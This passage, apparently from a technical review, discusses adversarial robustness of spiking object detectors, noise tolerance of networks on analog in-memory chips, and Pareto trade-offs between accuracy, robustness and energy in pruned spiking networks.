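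The evidence for robustness is weaker. The attack used an ordinary surrogate gradient and took ten steps of 0.01, with a limit of 0.1. It started from the original input, so it could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction. Kaczmarek describes no attack designed to get around the defences, two of which change the network while it runs. A longer attack that accounted for those changes might succeed much more often.

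A hardware setting can also help with both goals. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks on a GPU at reduced voltage. The lower voltage cut power by 34–39%, and the arithmetic errors it caused seemed to make the networks more robust to PGD.

Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, argue that how a network fails can depend on the kind of arithmetic it uses. They attacked four spiking object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around things in photographs. Only one, EMS-YOLO, met all three of their conditions for efficient neuromorphic chips: on-off pulses, additions instead of multiplications, and no large matrix products. A ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 lowered its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, yet it still reported 71% as many objects as before, nearly all of them wrong. A related conventional detector lost a similar share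 of its accuracy but also 99.6% of its detections. A safety monitor that counts detections would detect the conventional detector's failure but could miss EMS-YOLO's.

They also designed an attack that directly disturbs the membrane potentials. It raised EMS-YOLO's loss of accuracy from 92.0% to 94.4% and had almost no effect on the other three spiking detectors. But a stronger version of PGD, with 100 steps and adaptive step sizes, removed 89% of EMS-YOLO's detections, so the unusual failure nearly disappeared. The attacks were designed to lower the detector's confidence, and ten steps with imprecise gradients may have been too few to do so. Kang and Baek reject this explanation, partly because attacks made on other models did not work on EMS-YOLO. The question is still open because the study included only one detector of this kind and no full AutoAttack test, but none of the detectors was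 robust, whichever explanation is right.

EMS-YOLO was also hard to defend. In one run of 20 epochs, adversarial training lowered its clean score from 0.59 to 0.16 and raised its score under attack only from 0.05 to 0.08. Starting from a robust conventional network may reduce this difficulty somewhat. For pruned image classifiers, Schmolli and colleagues got 21.1% robust accuracy this way, but at most 8.8% when they trained the spiking network adversarially from scratch.

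### Noisy analog chips

An analog in-memory chip stores weights in memory devices and multiplies a whole matrix by a vector there in one step. This saves most of the energy needed to move weights, but the devices differ from one another and their values drift over time. A network on such a chip has to withstand random errors in its weights, which is a different problem from withstanding an attacker.

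In *AnalogNAS-Bench*, Bessalah, Abdelmoumen and colleagues (2025) simulated this noise for a standard collection of small convolutional networks. The networks share an overall layout but differ in a repeated module with six connections, each of which uses one of five operations. On CIFAR-10, the median accuracy was 90.4% without noise and 60.7% with it. Accuracy with noise correlated only weakly with accuracy without it (rank correlation 0.33) and with tolerance of low-precision numbers (0.34).

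Among networks that scored above 90% without noise, 1 × 1 convolutions made up 9.5% of the operations in the robust ones and 26.1% in the rest. Bessalah and colleagues think this is because a 1 × 1 convolution uses a smaller part of the memory array and is more exposed to noise. Robust networks used more 3 × 3 convolutions. With the same number of channels, a 3 × 3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1 × 1 convolution and needs nine times as much arithmetic, so a design that suits an analog chip may use a lot of energy on a digital one.

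The order of operations also affected accuracy. Two networks each had two 3 × 3 convolutions, one 1 × 1 convolution, two pooling operations (which average neighbouring values) and one connection that passed its input on unchanged. With noise, one scored 86.0% and the other 44.3%. Xie and colleagues found a much smaller effect of wiring among randomly wired networks on ordinary hardware. Training with simulated noise raised the median accuracy to 85.5%, but the accuracy of some designs never recovered.

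### Searching for several goals at once

An architecture search can combine its goals into one score, as NERO-Net did for clean and robust accuracy. The weights in the score then set in advance how much of one goal to give up for another. Alternatively, the search can keep every design on the Pareto front. A design is on the front if any other design that beats it on one goal does worse on another.

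A search with a single goal can pick a network that does poorly on another. Bessalah and colleagues compared search methods that aimed mainly for high accuracy after one day of drift. Random search found a design with 89.9% accuracy, close to the best possible 90.5%, but its accuracy varied by 3.7 points over a month, compared with 0.8 for the best design. An evolutionary search found a slightly less accurate design (89.3%) that varied by only 0.6 points.

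Schmolli and colleagues' pruned spiking networks illustrate the trade-off between accuracy, robustness and energy. Robust accuracy here is accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255.

| Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Estimated energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 27.9% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 90.9% | 28.2% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 89.5% | 26.1% | 6.1 |
| 99% | 85.2% | 22.9% | 8.6 |

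All four networks are on the Pareto front. The full network has the highest clean accuracy, the one with 70% of its weights removed is the most robust by a negligible margin, and the one with 99% removed uses the least energy. The network with 90% removed isn't the best on any single goal, but no other network beats it on all three. It may well be the best choice for a small device, since it loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points of robust accuracy but uses about a sixth of the energy.

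These energy estimates count only additions and compare spiking networks with one another. Over eight time steps, neurons sent pulses in about 12.5% of the steps in the full network and 14.3% in the most heavily pruned one. Based on calculations by Yan and colleagues, a conventional network with low-precision numbers and the same pruning would probably use less energy than either.

How the weights are chosen for removal matters as much as how many are removed. When Schmolli and colleagues removed 99% of the weights by size alone, clean accuracy fell to 44.9% and robust accuracy to 9.2%, far below the 85.2% and 22.9% in the table. Training also matters. With 90% of the weights removed, using stronger attacks during the original adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 26.1% to 40.0%, a bigger change than between any two rows of the table, but lowered clean accuracy from 89.5% to 83.2%.
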